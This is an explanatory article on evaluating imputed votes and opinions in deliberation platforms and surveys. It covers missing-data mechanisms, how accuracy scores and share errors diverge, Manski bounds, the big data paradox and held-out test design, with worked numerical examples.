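# How to check the accuracy of inferred collective preferences when most true answers are unknown

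## Inferred votes and the answers they are checked against

In the study of public opinion, imputation means filling in an answer that a person did not give, using that person's other answers or facts such as age and region. Online deliberation platforms impute votes, and pollsters impute opinions for districts where they reached only a few people. Some AI researchers now ask a language model how a particular person would have answered. Readers usually see only the resulting percentage of the public said to agree with something. This figure is hard to check because people never gave most of the answers it depends on, and nobody will ever collect them.

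In a French consultation in December 2025 and January 2026, the civic-technology platform Make.org asked the public how to fight the manipulation of information by foreign actors online. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) lists 8,968 participants, 559 propositions and 103,671 votes for this consultation. If every participant had voted on every proposition, there would have been about five million votes. The actual votes are 2% of that, roughly twelve per person.

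Researchers arrange such data in a vote matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per proposition. Here is an invented one, small enough to work through by hand:

| | A: media lessons in schools | B: fines for platforms that keep fake accounts | C: identity checks for social-media accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | agree | |
| Ben | disagree | | disagree |
| Chloé | | agree | agree |
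| David | disagree | disagree | |
| Emma | agree | agree | agree |
| Farid | | disagree | |

The usual summary is the support share, the fraction of voters who agree with a proposition. Among recorded votes, support is 50% for A, 60% for B and 67% for C, so a report would put C, identity checks, first, even though only three of the six people voted on it.

Real vote matrices have gaps even when participants are willing to vote. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, gives three reasons: participants come and go, new propositions arrive while voting is under way, and eventually there are too many for one person to read. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 conversations on Polis, an open-source platform where people vote agree, disagree or pass on short propositions, many of them written by other participants. The median participant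 voted on 15% of the available propositions in conversations that kept admitting new ones, and on 93% in those where the organisers kept the list short.

### Ways of filling the gaps

The simplest method gives everyone who did not vote on a proposition its average vote. Polis codes agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0, and fills each empty cell with the column's mean before it sorts participants into opinion groups (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). Ana, David and Farid would each receive +0.33 on identity checks, although nobody can cast that vote. Filling in averages doesn't change the support share, but it does affect the map of participants. Someone who cast few votes has a row made up mostly of averages, and so lands near the middle. Polis therefore drops most people with fewer than seven votes and pushes the rest outwards by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number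 of propositions and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. Grossi thinks the averaging could be criticised as crude, and also objects that imputation, even by more sophisticated methods, attributes attitudes to people who never agreed to them.

Collaborative filtering, which is also used to recommend films and products, fills in a missing vote by copying from people who vote alike. Ana voted like Emma, so Ana gets Emma's "agree" on identity checks. David and Ben both rejected media lessons, so David gets Ben's "disagree". Farid's one vote matches only David's, and David never voted on C, so Farid has no vote on C to copy. Matrix factorisation can still predict one. It gives each participant i and each proposition j a short list of numbers, called latent factors, and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded votes as well as possible. The predicted probability of agreement is σ(uᵢ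 · tⱼ), where uᵢ and tⱼ are the two lists and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Farid's numbers end up near David's and David's near Ben's, so Farid's predicted vote is probably "disagree". Filling the other gaps in the same way puts all three propositions at 50%, so identity checks lose their lead. We cannot tell from the matrix whether the lead or the tie is right. The experiments in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) used real Polis conversations whose missing votes had been filled in by matrix factorisation.

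*Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) describes live dialogues on Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peace-building. These dialogues leave time for only about ten votes per person on each question. The paper's model assumes that a few underlying patterns explain most of the votes. It predicts each participant's probability of agreeing with each answer, then averages those probabilities to estimate the answer's share of support. New propositions are a problem for any such method because they have hardly any votes to learn from. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues) addresses this with STUMP, which combines a language model with latent factors. The language model turns a proposition's wording into numbers, and a fitted conversion places those numbers on the same scale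 as the participants' factors. STUMP can then use votes on older propositions with similar meanings to predict votes on a new one.

Pollsters more often start from people's demographics than from their votes on other questions. Their standard tool is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction* (Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman, 2024) sums up as "model-predict-aggregate". For example, a town might have 4,000 adults under 45 and 6,000 aged 45 or over, and a survey might reach 20 of the younger group and 80 of the older.

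1. Model: fit a regression of opinion on age group. In the sample 14 of the 20 younger people agree (70%) and 32 of the 80 older people (40%).
2. Predict: estimate agreement in each demographic cell. With only 20 respondents, the model pulls the younger group's figure towards the overall average, say to 65%, and moves the older group's only to 41%. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage.
3. Aggregate: weight each cell by its census count, (4,000 × 0.65 + 6,000 × 0.41) / 10,000, which gives 50.6%.

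In the raw sample, 46% were in favour. Real applications use many more cells, formed by crossing age with sex, education and region, and a lot of those cells contain one respondent or none.

The Fay–Herriot model, published by the statisticians Robert Fay and Roger Herriot in 1979, works with data on whole areas. It combines an area's direct estimate (the share computed from its own respondents, with survey weights) with a regression prediction based on features of the area such as average income. The direct estimate gets the weight s²/(s² + v), where v is its sampling variance and s² is the variance of the areas' true values around the regression prediction. The final estimate for a district with 2,000 respondents therefore stays close to the direct estimate, while the one for a district with fifteen comes mostly from the regression. Both Fay–Herriot and MRP are methods of small-area estimation,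 which uses information from elsewhere to make estimates for places or groups with few respondents.

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers in place of a real or described person. Lequeu and colleagues told the model Qwen3-8B which propositions a participant had supported and opposed, then asked it whether the same person would approve of another. They tried this only on three small consultations, because a Europe-wide one with 54,421 participants would have required about 250 million such questions. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) instead uses a language model's predictions to choose the next question and whom to ask, under a fixed budget.

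### Why a vote is missing

All these methods use the answers people gave to infer the ones they did not give. Whether this works depends heavily on why the answers are missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases.

A vote is missing completely at random if the reason it is missing is unrelated to the person or the proposition. This would be true of Ana's missing votes if a platform chose propositions with equal probability and she stopped after two because her train had arrived. Polis chose propositions this way until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a software bug that Gelauff describes. Even then, participants decided when to stop, so their missing votes were not necessarily missing completely at random.

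A missing vote is "missing at random" if, given the recorded information, whether it is missing does not depend on the vote itself. The name is confusing, because this condition is weaker than being missing purely by chance. Algorithms that choose what to show next can produce such gaps. In its normal mode, Polis favours propositions that have already attracted agreement. Gelauff calculates that a proposition with only ten agrees gets 121 times the priority of one with only ten disagrees, other things being equal, and that with thirty votes each the ratio is 961. A few early passes can also keep a proposition's priority low for a long time. Whether Ana sees proposition C then depends on other people's recorded votes, not on her own opinion of it. An analyst can in principle use those records to correct for the routing. Without that correction, the results will overstate how often people agree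 with propositions in general, because well-liked propositions collect more of the votes.

Selective missingness, where a vote is absent because of what it would have been, is the hard case. Ana, David and Farid may all have seen the proposition on identity checks, disliked it and closed the page. True support is then 33% (two out of six), compared with 67% from the recorded votes and 50% from the look-alike method. The method would get Ana's vote wrong because it infers "agree" from Emma, who stayed and was in favour.

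There is some evidence that people pass on propositions they dislike instead of voting against them. Gelauff compared 1,212 propositions that moderators later rejected with others from the same conversations that had as many votes. The rejected propositions drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement. An increase in passes accounted for 6.7 points of that difference, and there was no clear rise in disagreement. These results would fit equally well if moderators had removed propositions because they were confusing, in which case a pass would not hide an opinion.

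An analyst can rarely tell from the matrix alone which of these situations applies. The *Sparse Matrix* page of The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, has a picture of a full conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which yellow stands for both "pass" and "did not see". The data files that Polis exports record passes but not which propositions each participant was shown, so a proposition that someone saw and left without responding looks the same as one that never appeared.

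Whole rows can also be missing, because most of the public never joins a consultation. Kennedy and colleagues assume that everyone within a cell has the same chance of entering the sample, which is MRP's version of missing at random. If the young people who respond are angrier than those who don't, census weights will not correct the estimate.

Some filled cells contain votes that nobody cast. When a participant submits a proposition, Polis records an "agree" for them without asking. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their positions on their own propositions, and the prediction was "disagree" for 18.5% of the 6,980 propositions with enough data. Many of these predictions may be wrong, but a researcher who treats all recorded votes as the truth is relying in part on votes that Polis imputed.

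### What the imputation is for

A completed matrix is usually a means to some other number or conclusion, called the target quantity. Possible target quantities differ a great deal. Suppose that in the example Ana, Chloé and Emma live in cities and the other three live in villages.

| Target quantity | Question in the example | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| One person's vote | Does David agree with identity checks? | The wrong answer for David |
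| Support share | What fraction of all six agrees? | Too high or too low a fraction |
| A group's share | What fraction of the villagers agrees? | Too high or too low a fraction among villagers |
| Gap between groups | How far apart are city and village? | A gap that is too wide, too narrow or reversed |
| Pattern of opinion camps | Who votes alike? | The wrong people together, or the wrong number of camps |
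| Decision | Which proposition goes to the ministry? | A different winner |

The same predictions can be accurate by one row of this table and inaccurate by another, so accuracy can only be judged once a row has been chosen. Suppose that, on identity checks, Ana actually disagrees, David agrees and Farid disagrees. The look-alike method predicted agree, disagree and disagree, so it got one of the three votes right. Its estimate of overall support, 50%, is still exactly right because the two mistakes cancel. But it greatly overstates the gap between city and village, predicting that every city dweller is in favour and every villager against, a gap of 100 points, when the true shares in favour are 67% and 33%.

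Published results show the same ambiguity. With about fifteen votes per participant, the Remesh model of Bilich and colleagues predicted about 70–80% of hidden votes correctly and gave a margin of ±1.5% for the support share, at one standard deviation. The method looks mediocre to a reader who sees only the accuracy figure, but excellent to one who sees only the margin. The margin expresses confidence based on the model's own assumptions, and the comparison with hidden votes does not test it. Kennedy and colleagues note that, in surveys generally, the best model for predicting individuals may not be the best for estimating a population average. Lequeu and colleagues built a benchmark of fourteen consultations around a similar concern.

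Opinion camps are also hard to check, because two analysts can derive different camps from identical votes. Polis updates its groups continuously, each time starting from the previous grouping. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes of 112 conversations from scratch, with the platform's other settings unchanged, the number of groups matched the published number in only 70. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better. An evaluator therefore has to settle on a grouping method before asking whether imputation distorted the camps.

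A decision also needs a rule for turning votes into an outcome. Grossi discusses two ways to choose a short list of propositions that represents everyone. One is meant to give a large group that agrees a proportional share of the list, and the other to give as many people as possible at least one proposition they approve of. An imputation error could change the list under one rule but not the other.

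### Inferred preferences as input to AI

Part of the interest in these methods comes from people who want the public to have a say in how AI systems behave. The AI company Anthropic has used Polis with about a thousand US adults to draft a founding document for language models. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) mentions AI governance and AI assistants' medical advice among the subjects of such dialogues.

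*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the most powerful AI systems should pursue the will of humanity, represented as a "will matrix" with a row for every human being that records which futures that person would want. The paper leaves open how to combine the rows into a single choice. Asking people directly could fill in only a tiny fraction of the matrix, so in practice almost all of its entries would be inferred.

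Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, report proposals to simulate whole citizens' assemblies and align AI systems with the outcome. They are wary of these proposals because they think a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure that measures it, and that inferred judgements can help a public understand itself but should not bind it. Better validation would not answer that objection, because it can only show whether the predicted votes, shares or rankings match what people would have said if asked in a particular way.

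### The partial truths available

For that narrower question, researchers have four substitutes for the full set of answers:

- They can hide some recorded votes from the model and compare its predictions with these held-out votes, although this tests only the cells that participants chose to fill.
- They can draw an audit sample, a set of person-proposition pairs chosen by chance, and go and ask for the true answers.
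- They can compare imputed totals with an outside total, such as an election result, where one exists for the same question and the same population.
- They can generate a simulated population whose every answer they know, delete most of the answers and see what a method recovers, as Kennedy and colleagues do with 20,000 artificial people.

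## What an average accuracy score cannot show

Evaluators usually compare predicted votes with true answers by reporting accuracy, the percentage of predicted votes that are correct. Accuracy treats all wrong votes alike, but the direction of a mistake matters for a support share, because a wrong "agree" raises the share and a wrong "disagree" lowers it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

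Suppose a method predicts a vote for every participant. A false agree is a predicted "agree" for someone who actually disagrees, and a false disagree is the reverse. Then:

- accuracy = 1 − (false agrees + false disagrees) / participants
- error in the support share = (false agrees − false disagrees) / participants

Accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of mistake, and the share depends on their difference. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, uses this distinction to explain why good classifiers can be poor at estimating shares. Here are four methods applied to 1,000 participants, of whom 600 really agree:

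| False agrees | False disagrees | Accuracy | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 60% |
| 75 | 25 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 50% |

The first method reports the right share, and the last turns a clear majority into a tie. An accuracy of 90% guarantees only that the inferred share is within 10 points of the true one. Recorded votes lower this limit slightly. If the method had to predict only 700 of the 1,000 votes, the limit would be 7 points. In Make.org's French consultation, participants cast only about 2% of the possible votes, so the recorded votes would barely lower the limit.

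Mistakes that cancel on one proposition may not cancel on the next. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example in which an imperfect classifier counts exactly the right number of positive cases, but warns that counting predictions is still a flawed method in general. The balance between wrong "agree" and wrong "disagree" predictions depends on how many people actually agree. A model that misclassifies 10% of the people who agree and 10% of the people who disagree is 90% accurate on every proposition. Where opinion splits evenly, it correctly reports 50% agreement. Where 90% agree, it reports 82%, because it misclassifies 9% of all participants as disagreeing and only 1% as agreeing. Where 10% agree, it reports 18%. An evaluator who tested this model only on evenly split propositions would find no error in the shares, although the model makes every consensus look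 weaker than it is.

Accuracy figures usually average over many propositions as well. Lequeu and colleagues give an example in which a model infers 75% of hidden votes correctly while approval of one popular proposition drops from 80% to 40%. If 80% is the true figure, at least 40% of the votes on that proposition must be wrong, so average accuracy on the other propositions must be above 75%.

Squared error, the usual score for numerical predictions, has the same limitation. Kennedy and colleagues show this with two people whose true value is 0:

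| | Predictions | Average individual squared error | Predicted mean | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | −2 and 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Model 2's average squared error for individuals is eight times Model 1's, but its estimate of the mean is exactly right. Squaring each error removes its sign, so opposite errors cannot cancel. The average individual squared error always equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the individual errors (0.25 + 0.25 for Model 1, 0 + 4 for Model 2), and only the first part affects a population average. Kennedy and colleagues therefore base their scoring rules for MRP on the sum of the signed errors, weighting each demographic cell by its census count and squaring only the total. Model 2 is still not a good model, because its mean would be badly wrong in a town with many more people like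 the first person than like the second.

### Guessing the likelier vote

Some errors in the estimated share of people who agree arise when an analyst turns probabilities into votes. Suppose 1,000 people have not voted on a proposition, and a model correctly gives each of them a 60% chance of agreeing. If the analyst fills in the more likely vote for each person, all 1,000 are recorded as agreeing. About 600 of these votes are correct, so accuracy is about 60%, but the analyst reports 100% support when true support is about 60%.

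The analyst could instead draw each vote at random, with a 60% chance of "agree". A drawn vote is correct if it and the true vote are both "agree" (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both "disagree" (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), so accuracy falls to 52%. But reported support is now about 60%, which is right, while the more accurate method misstates it by 40 points.

An analyst who needs only the share can avoid the choice by averaging the probabilities, as MRP does. Other uses need a definite vote in every cell. Lequeu and colleagues, for example, define a completed matrix as one whose entries are all +1 or −1.

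Numerical data show the same trade-off. Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values*, generated artificial data, deleted half of the outcome values and filled them in two ways. One was to use a regression's best prediction. The other was to add random noise to that prediction, about as large as the regression's typical error. These are the results when the predictors explained about a fifth of the variation and the values went missing purely by chance:

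| | Truth | Best prediction | Prediction plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of filled-in values | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of the outcome | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Cases above the true 90th percentile | 10% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the main predictor | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Adding noise to the regression's predictions doubled the squared error, because each filled-in value now combined the regression's own error with noise of the same variance. It also restored the spread, the extremes and the correlation almost exactly. Without noise, the best predictions cluster near the middle, so the top tenth of cases, which in an opinion survey might be a strongly held minority view, shrank by almost half. Predictive methods can also make this group too large. On similar data, softImpute, a matrix-factorisation program, put 17.7% of cases in it.

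*Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) also reports a lower root-mean-square error for regression predictions (0.60) than for random draws that preserve the true distribution (0.84), in another simulation. An alternative is to judge methods by a later analysis of the completed data, but this works only if people will actually run that analysis. In this simulation, the two methods look about equally good when the analysis predicts the filled-in variable from the complete one.

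How well a language model reproduces a group's answers depends heavily on whether researchers ask it for one answer per person or for a distribution of answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared the two methods using a divergence score that is zero when the simulated and real distributions match. Single answers scored between 0.056 and 0.090 and requested distributions scored between 0.011 and 0.023, but predictions for individuals stayed weak.

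In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 respondents to the US General Social Survey from six facts about each person. On whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest individual agreement, by a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large misses more heavily, but it predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree, when 4% did. GPT-5.4-mini placed every respondent in one of the two "agree" categories. On a second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, more formal prompts raised Claude's individual agreement on average but moved its distribution of answers further from the real one and slightly increased its squared error. The agreement measure can rise just because predictions become more spread out, and Huang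 and Lee attribute this gain to changes in the spread and mean of the predictions.

Accuracy can also be a poor way to choose between methods. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) deleted half the answers to ten opinion questions and filled them in with 84 set-ups of a language model. They ranked the set-ups by accuracy and by how well they recovered the statistical relationship between the opinion and political ideology. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.32 at most. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1, but chance variation alone would have limited it to about 0.6 or 0.7. The correlation was near zero or negative when the chance of an answer being deleted depended on the answer itself. With a smaller model from the same family, however, the more accurate set-ups did tend to recover the relationship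 better. So accuracy is sometimes a usable guide, but a researcher would have to test how well the relationship is recovered to know when.

### Groups whose errors offset each other

A correct overall share can hide large errors about groups. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where true support is 30% in the first and 70% in the second. If a model imputes 50% to both, its estimate of overall support is exactly right at 50%, but it shows no gap between the groups when the true gap is 40 points. The error in the gap is the second group's error minus the first's: −20 − (+20) = −40 points.

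Checking that a model is equally accurate for two groups does not reveal whether it has erased the disagreement between them. Lequeu and colleagues describe two groups with opposite views on two propositions, and a model that predicts 50% support for both propositions in both groups. The predictions are equally bad for each group, so a conventional fairness measure shows no disparity, even though the groups' disagreement is missing from the results.

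Offsetting errors can also make a sound correction look harmful. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, the simulated population has the wrong mix of people, and the predicted answers are wrong as well. Call the two groups older and younger:

| | Older | Younger | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 50% of people, 30% agree | 50% of people, 70% agree | 50% |
| Simulated population | 70% of people, 40% agree | 30% of people, 80% agree | 52% |
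| Simulated, with the mix corrected | 50% of people, 40% agree | 50% of people, 80% agree | 60% |

The first estimate, 52%, is only 2 points too high. Hou and Wang split this error into two parts. The composition error, from having too many older people, is 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.20 × 0.80 = −0.08. The response error, from predicting 10 points too much support in each group, is 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.10 = +0.10. Correcting the age mix to match the census removes the composition error but leaves the response error, so the estimate moves further from the truth, from 52% to 60%.

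An evaluator who knew only the true overall figure would wrongly prefer the uncorrected estimate. That estimate is accurate only because two unrelated errors happen to roughly cancel, and on the next question both may push it in the same direction. Census weights change how much each kind of person counts, but they don't correct the model's predictions for each kind. Detecting errors in those predictions requires real answers from the groups concerned.

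### Correct shares, lost connections

Even a method that gets every share right, in every group, can be wrong about which opinions go together. Suppose 1,000 people consider two propositions. Half agree with both and half disagree with both, so each proposition has 50% support. A method that fills in the propositions separately, drawing each vote with a 50% chance of "agree", produces roughly this:

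| | True number of people | Imputed number |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with both | 500 | 250 |
| Agree with the first only | 0 | 250 |
| Agree with the second only | 0 | 250 |
| Disagree with both | 500 | 250 |

Both shares are still 50%, but the two opinion camps have disappeared, and the generated data assign half the public combinations of views that nobody actually holds. Support for adopting the two propositions as a package falls from 50% to 25%. Hou and Wang give the equivalent result for regression, where the slope for predicting one answer from the other is 1 in the human data and 0 in the generated data.

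Random drawing, which corrected the support share earlier, weakens the association between two answers when the draws are independent. Some of the association comes from differences between kinds of people, as when younger people favour both propositions. Independent draws preserve this part if the predicted probabilities differ by age. The rest comes from differences among people with the same recorded characteristics, and independent draws remove it. A model that uses more information about each person, such as their past votes, therefore loses less of the association.

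Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, measured the loss in European Social Survey data using Cronbach's alpha, an index of how closely people's answers to related questions go together, which usually lies between 0 and 1. When they trained a model on single questions and tested it in new countries, its answer distributions were close to the real ones (a divergence of 0.014), but its alphas were off by 0.49 on average. A version that took each person's previous answers into account cut the alpha error to 0.09 but raised the divergence to 0.045. Their own method generates whole questionnaires, then reweights them until the answer shares match those of the single-question model. It had an alpha error of 0.03 and a divergence of 0.014, so the trade-off is avoidable, at least where complete questionnaires are available for training.

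Simulated answers can also be more consistent with one another than real answers are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which simulated philosophers' views correlate more strongly than real philosophers' do, along with other findings that models answer too consistently. Van Buuren's best predictions similarly raised a correlation from 0.48 to 0.60. An evaluator can't assume the error runs in a known direction and adjust for it.

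### What the recorded votes leave open

An analyst who had everyone's true answers could detect all of these failures. When some answers are missing, no score on recorded votes can remove all the uncertainty. Suppose 300 of 1,000 participants voted on a proposition and 210 of them (70%) agreed. True support could be anywhere from 21% (210 of 1,000), if none of the other 700 would have agreed, to 91% (910 of 1,000), if all of them would have.

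Limits of this kind are known as Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. They follow from a simple sum:

true share = (voters' share × fraction who voted) + (non-voters' share × fraction who did not)

The only figure missing from the records is the level of support among non-voters, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The interval is therefore as wide as the fraction of votes that are missing, here 70 points. Recruiting more participants who vote at the same rate would not narrow the interval. In the French consultation, only 2% of possible votes were recorded, so the average width is 98 points.

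*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the bounds to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from summer 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 responded, about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of ±2.5 points. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, the result becomes 50.1% ± 49.3 points. The second margin is a worst-case typical error, and the comparable conventional figure is 1.3 points, not 2.5. Weighting respondents by age or education doesn't narrow the ±49.3-point range.

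Bounds this wide show how much of a precise result comes from assumptions, even though nobody thinks that all the non-respondents supported the same candidate. Dominitz and Manski then narrow the bounds by adding assumptions. If Trump's support among non-respondents was between 30% and 70%, the margin of error shrinks to 19.7 points. If it was 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5% ± 5.1 points, and Trump's lead is no longer clear.

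An analyst can do the same for a vote matrix by choosing a limit on how far non-voters differ from voters. If they differ by at most 20 points in the example, between 50% and 90% of the 700 non-voters agree, which adds between 350 and 630 people to the 210. True support is then between 56% and 84%. Repeating this for several limits is a form of sensitivity analysis:

| Largest difference assumed between non-voters and voters | Possible true support |
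|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 10 points | 63% to 77% |
| 20 points | 56% to 84% |
| 30 points | 49% to 91% |
| No limit | 21% to 91% |

The table also shows that the proposition keeps its majority unless fewer than 290 of the 700 non-voters agree, which would put their agreement about 29 points below the voters'. A reader who finds that gap implausible can accept the majority without believing the 70% figure. Setting bounds on which proposition wins is harder because several propositions' shares can vary at once.

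Choosing the limit requires evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which uses election polls as an example, suggests following up people who did not respond and comparing the findings with election results. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.14 between responding and the opinion itself for one question in the American National Election Studies, and adjusting for it changed the shares only modestly. This is mildly reassuring about that question, but the estimate relies on a statistical model of who responds, and a deliberation platform may lose different people for different reasons.

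Recording who saw each proposition could narrow the bounds without any guess about opinions. Suppose the platform had shown the proposition to 400 people chosen at random, of whom 300 voted and 100 skipped it. The 600 who never saw it should resemble those 400, apart from chance, so the main uncertainty is how the 100 who skipped would have voted. True support then lies between 210 / 400 and 310 / 400, or 52.5% and 77.5%. Polis exports don't record who saw which proposition, so an analyst working from them can't do this calculation.

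Bounds can be narrow when less is unknown. *Bounding MrP* (2026) covers the case where the census gives, for example, a district's age and education distributions separately but not jointly. The resulting range of MRP estimates was small in both of its applications. Those bounds do not account for possible differences between respondents and non-respondents within a cell.

### Why hidden votes cannot test the assumption

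The data may not show whether non-voters resemble voters. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that, in the basic case of one partly recorded variable, no data could refute the claim that missingness is unrelated to the variable's value, because any set of recorded answers is compatible with that claim.

Two versions of the example show why. In the first, 70% of non-voters agree, so true support is 70%. In the second, 20% of them agree, so true support is 35%. The same 300 people cast the same votes in both. If an analyst hides 60 of those votes and predicts them from the rest, the accuracy and the final estimate of support will be identical in both versions. That estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 17.5 percentage points in one of them.

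*No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for recommender systems and similar settings. The result applies when a few users and items account for most of the ratings and nobody controlled which ratings were collected. For the vast majority of user–item pairs, many sets of true ratings ("possible worlds") fit the recorded ones, and no test-set score can reliably bound a model's true error across these worlds. Reweighting the test set to correct for selection doesn't solve the problem, and neither do some assumptions that make preferences more predictable. The one exception in Nickel's argument is that an ordinary test set is valid if researchers choose the pairs at random from all the pairs they care about.

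### Why a large selected sample can mislead

A very large number of votes may look like a safeguard against all this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it often isn't. For any set of truthful answers, however they came in, the average among the people who responded differs from the population average by exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that responded, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between responding and holding the opinion. In the version of the example where true support is 35%, f is 0.3, σ is 0.48 and ρ is also 0.48. Multiplying 0.48 × 1.53 × 0.48 gives 0.35, the difference between the recorded support of 70% and the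 true support of 35%.

Under random sampling, the size of ρ is typically about one divided by the square root of the population size, which is less than 0.0001 for the roughly 140 million people who voted in the 2016 US presidential election. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ can be further from zero. Meng compared a large pre-election survey with the election result and estimated ρ at about −0.005 for Trump supporters, which means they were very slightly less likely to report their choice.

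Meng then calculates the error that such a correlation would cause in a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. The error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of only 400 people has about the same typical error (0.5 / √400). Yet the usual formula would give the large sample a 95% margin of ±0.06 points, about one-fortieth of the actual error. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

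Adding more simulated respondents can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. Hou and Wang consider a question on which 45% of people agree and a model that generates "agree" 50% of the time. With 100 generated answers, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value 81% of the time. With 1,000 answers, it does so only 11% of the time, because the interval has narrowed around the wrong value.

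The identity also shows how much imputation can help. If a model's errors average zero among the people who voted, the same formula gives the error in the completed support share, up to its sign, with the model's errors in place of the opinions. A good model reduces σ by making those errors smaller, and may reduce ρ by explaining part of why people abstain. If voting still depends on opinion among people with the same record, some of the bias remains.

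Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the "effective sample size" survey researchers usually report also leaves out ρ, because it accounts only for uneven weights. Estimating ρ requires a reliable figure for the whole population. Meng used the 2016 election result, and *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how researchers used official US counts of COVID-19 vaccinations to measure ρ in large surveys of vaccine uptake.

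## Hiding votes that were already collected

Votes that people have already cast are the easiest true answers to obtain. An evaluator hides some of them, fits the model to the rest and compares its predictions with the hidden votes. Lequeu and colleagues randomly divide each consultation's votes into three parts. They fit each model to 70% of the votes, use another 15% to choose its settings and measure its accuracy on the last 15%. If they chose the settings and measured accuracy on the same votes, the best score among dozens of settings would be partly due to luck. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, use tenfold cross-validation instead. They divide the answers into ten parts, hide each part in turn and refit the model every time, so every answer is tested once.

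Held-out votes test predictions of individual votes better than they test estimates of support shares. The French consultation had about 185 votes per proposition, so a 15% test set contains about 28 votes on each. A share computed from 28 votes has a typical error of about 9 percentage points, so it can reveal only large errors in the imputed share. More votes per proposition would make smaller errors detectable.

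### What to hide

The right votes to hide depend on which gaps the model will have to fill in practice.

| Hidden votes | Real use that this imitates | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single votes chosen at random | Filling gaps for people who voted on other propositions | Can the model complete a partly filled row? |
| All votes by some participants | Inferring the views of people who never took part | Can it predict people from their age, region and so on? |
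| All votes on some propositions | Estimating support for a new proposition | Can it predict votes from the wording? |
| The votes of a whole group | Filling in for a group that dropped out | Do patterns in other groups carry over to this one? |
| The latest votes | Predicting votes in a consultation that is still running | Can it cope with new propositions and changing opinions? |

The same method can score very differently under two of these designs. Here is another invented matrix, this time complete:

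| | More bus lanes | Lower speed limit | More parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaëlle | agree | agree | disagree |
| Hugo | agree | agree | disagree |
| Inès | agree | agree | disagree |
| Jules | agree | agree | disagree |
| Karim | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Léa | disagree | disagree | agree |

The method copies the vote of whoever best matches the person's other votes. If the person has no other votes, it uses the majority vote.

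1. Hide one vote at a time. When Léa's vote on parking is hidden, her other two votes match Karim's, so she gets his "agree", which is correct. This works for all 18 votes, and accuracy is 100%.
2. Hide one participant at a time. When Léa's whole row is hidden, there is nothing to match, so she gets the majority vote on each proposition, and all three predictions are wrong. The same happens to Karim. The other four people's 12 votes are all correct, and accuracy is 12 out of 18, or 67%.

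The first score applies to people who have already voted on most of the propositions, and the second to people for whom the platform has no data. If the platform quoted the 100% and then used the method for residents who had never logged in, it would give every one of them the majority's views and report that they unanimously wanted more bus lanes. The method would fail completely if the platform hid all the votes on parking, because there would be none to copy.

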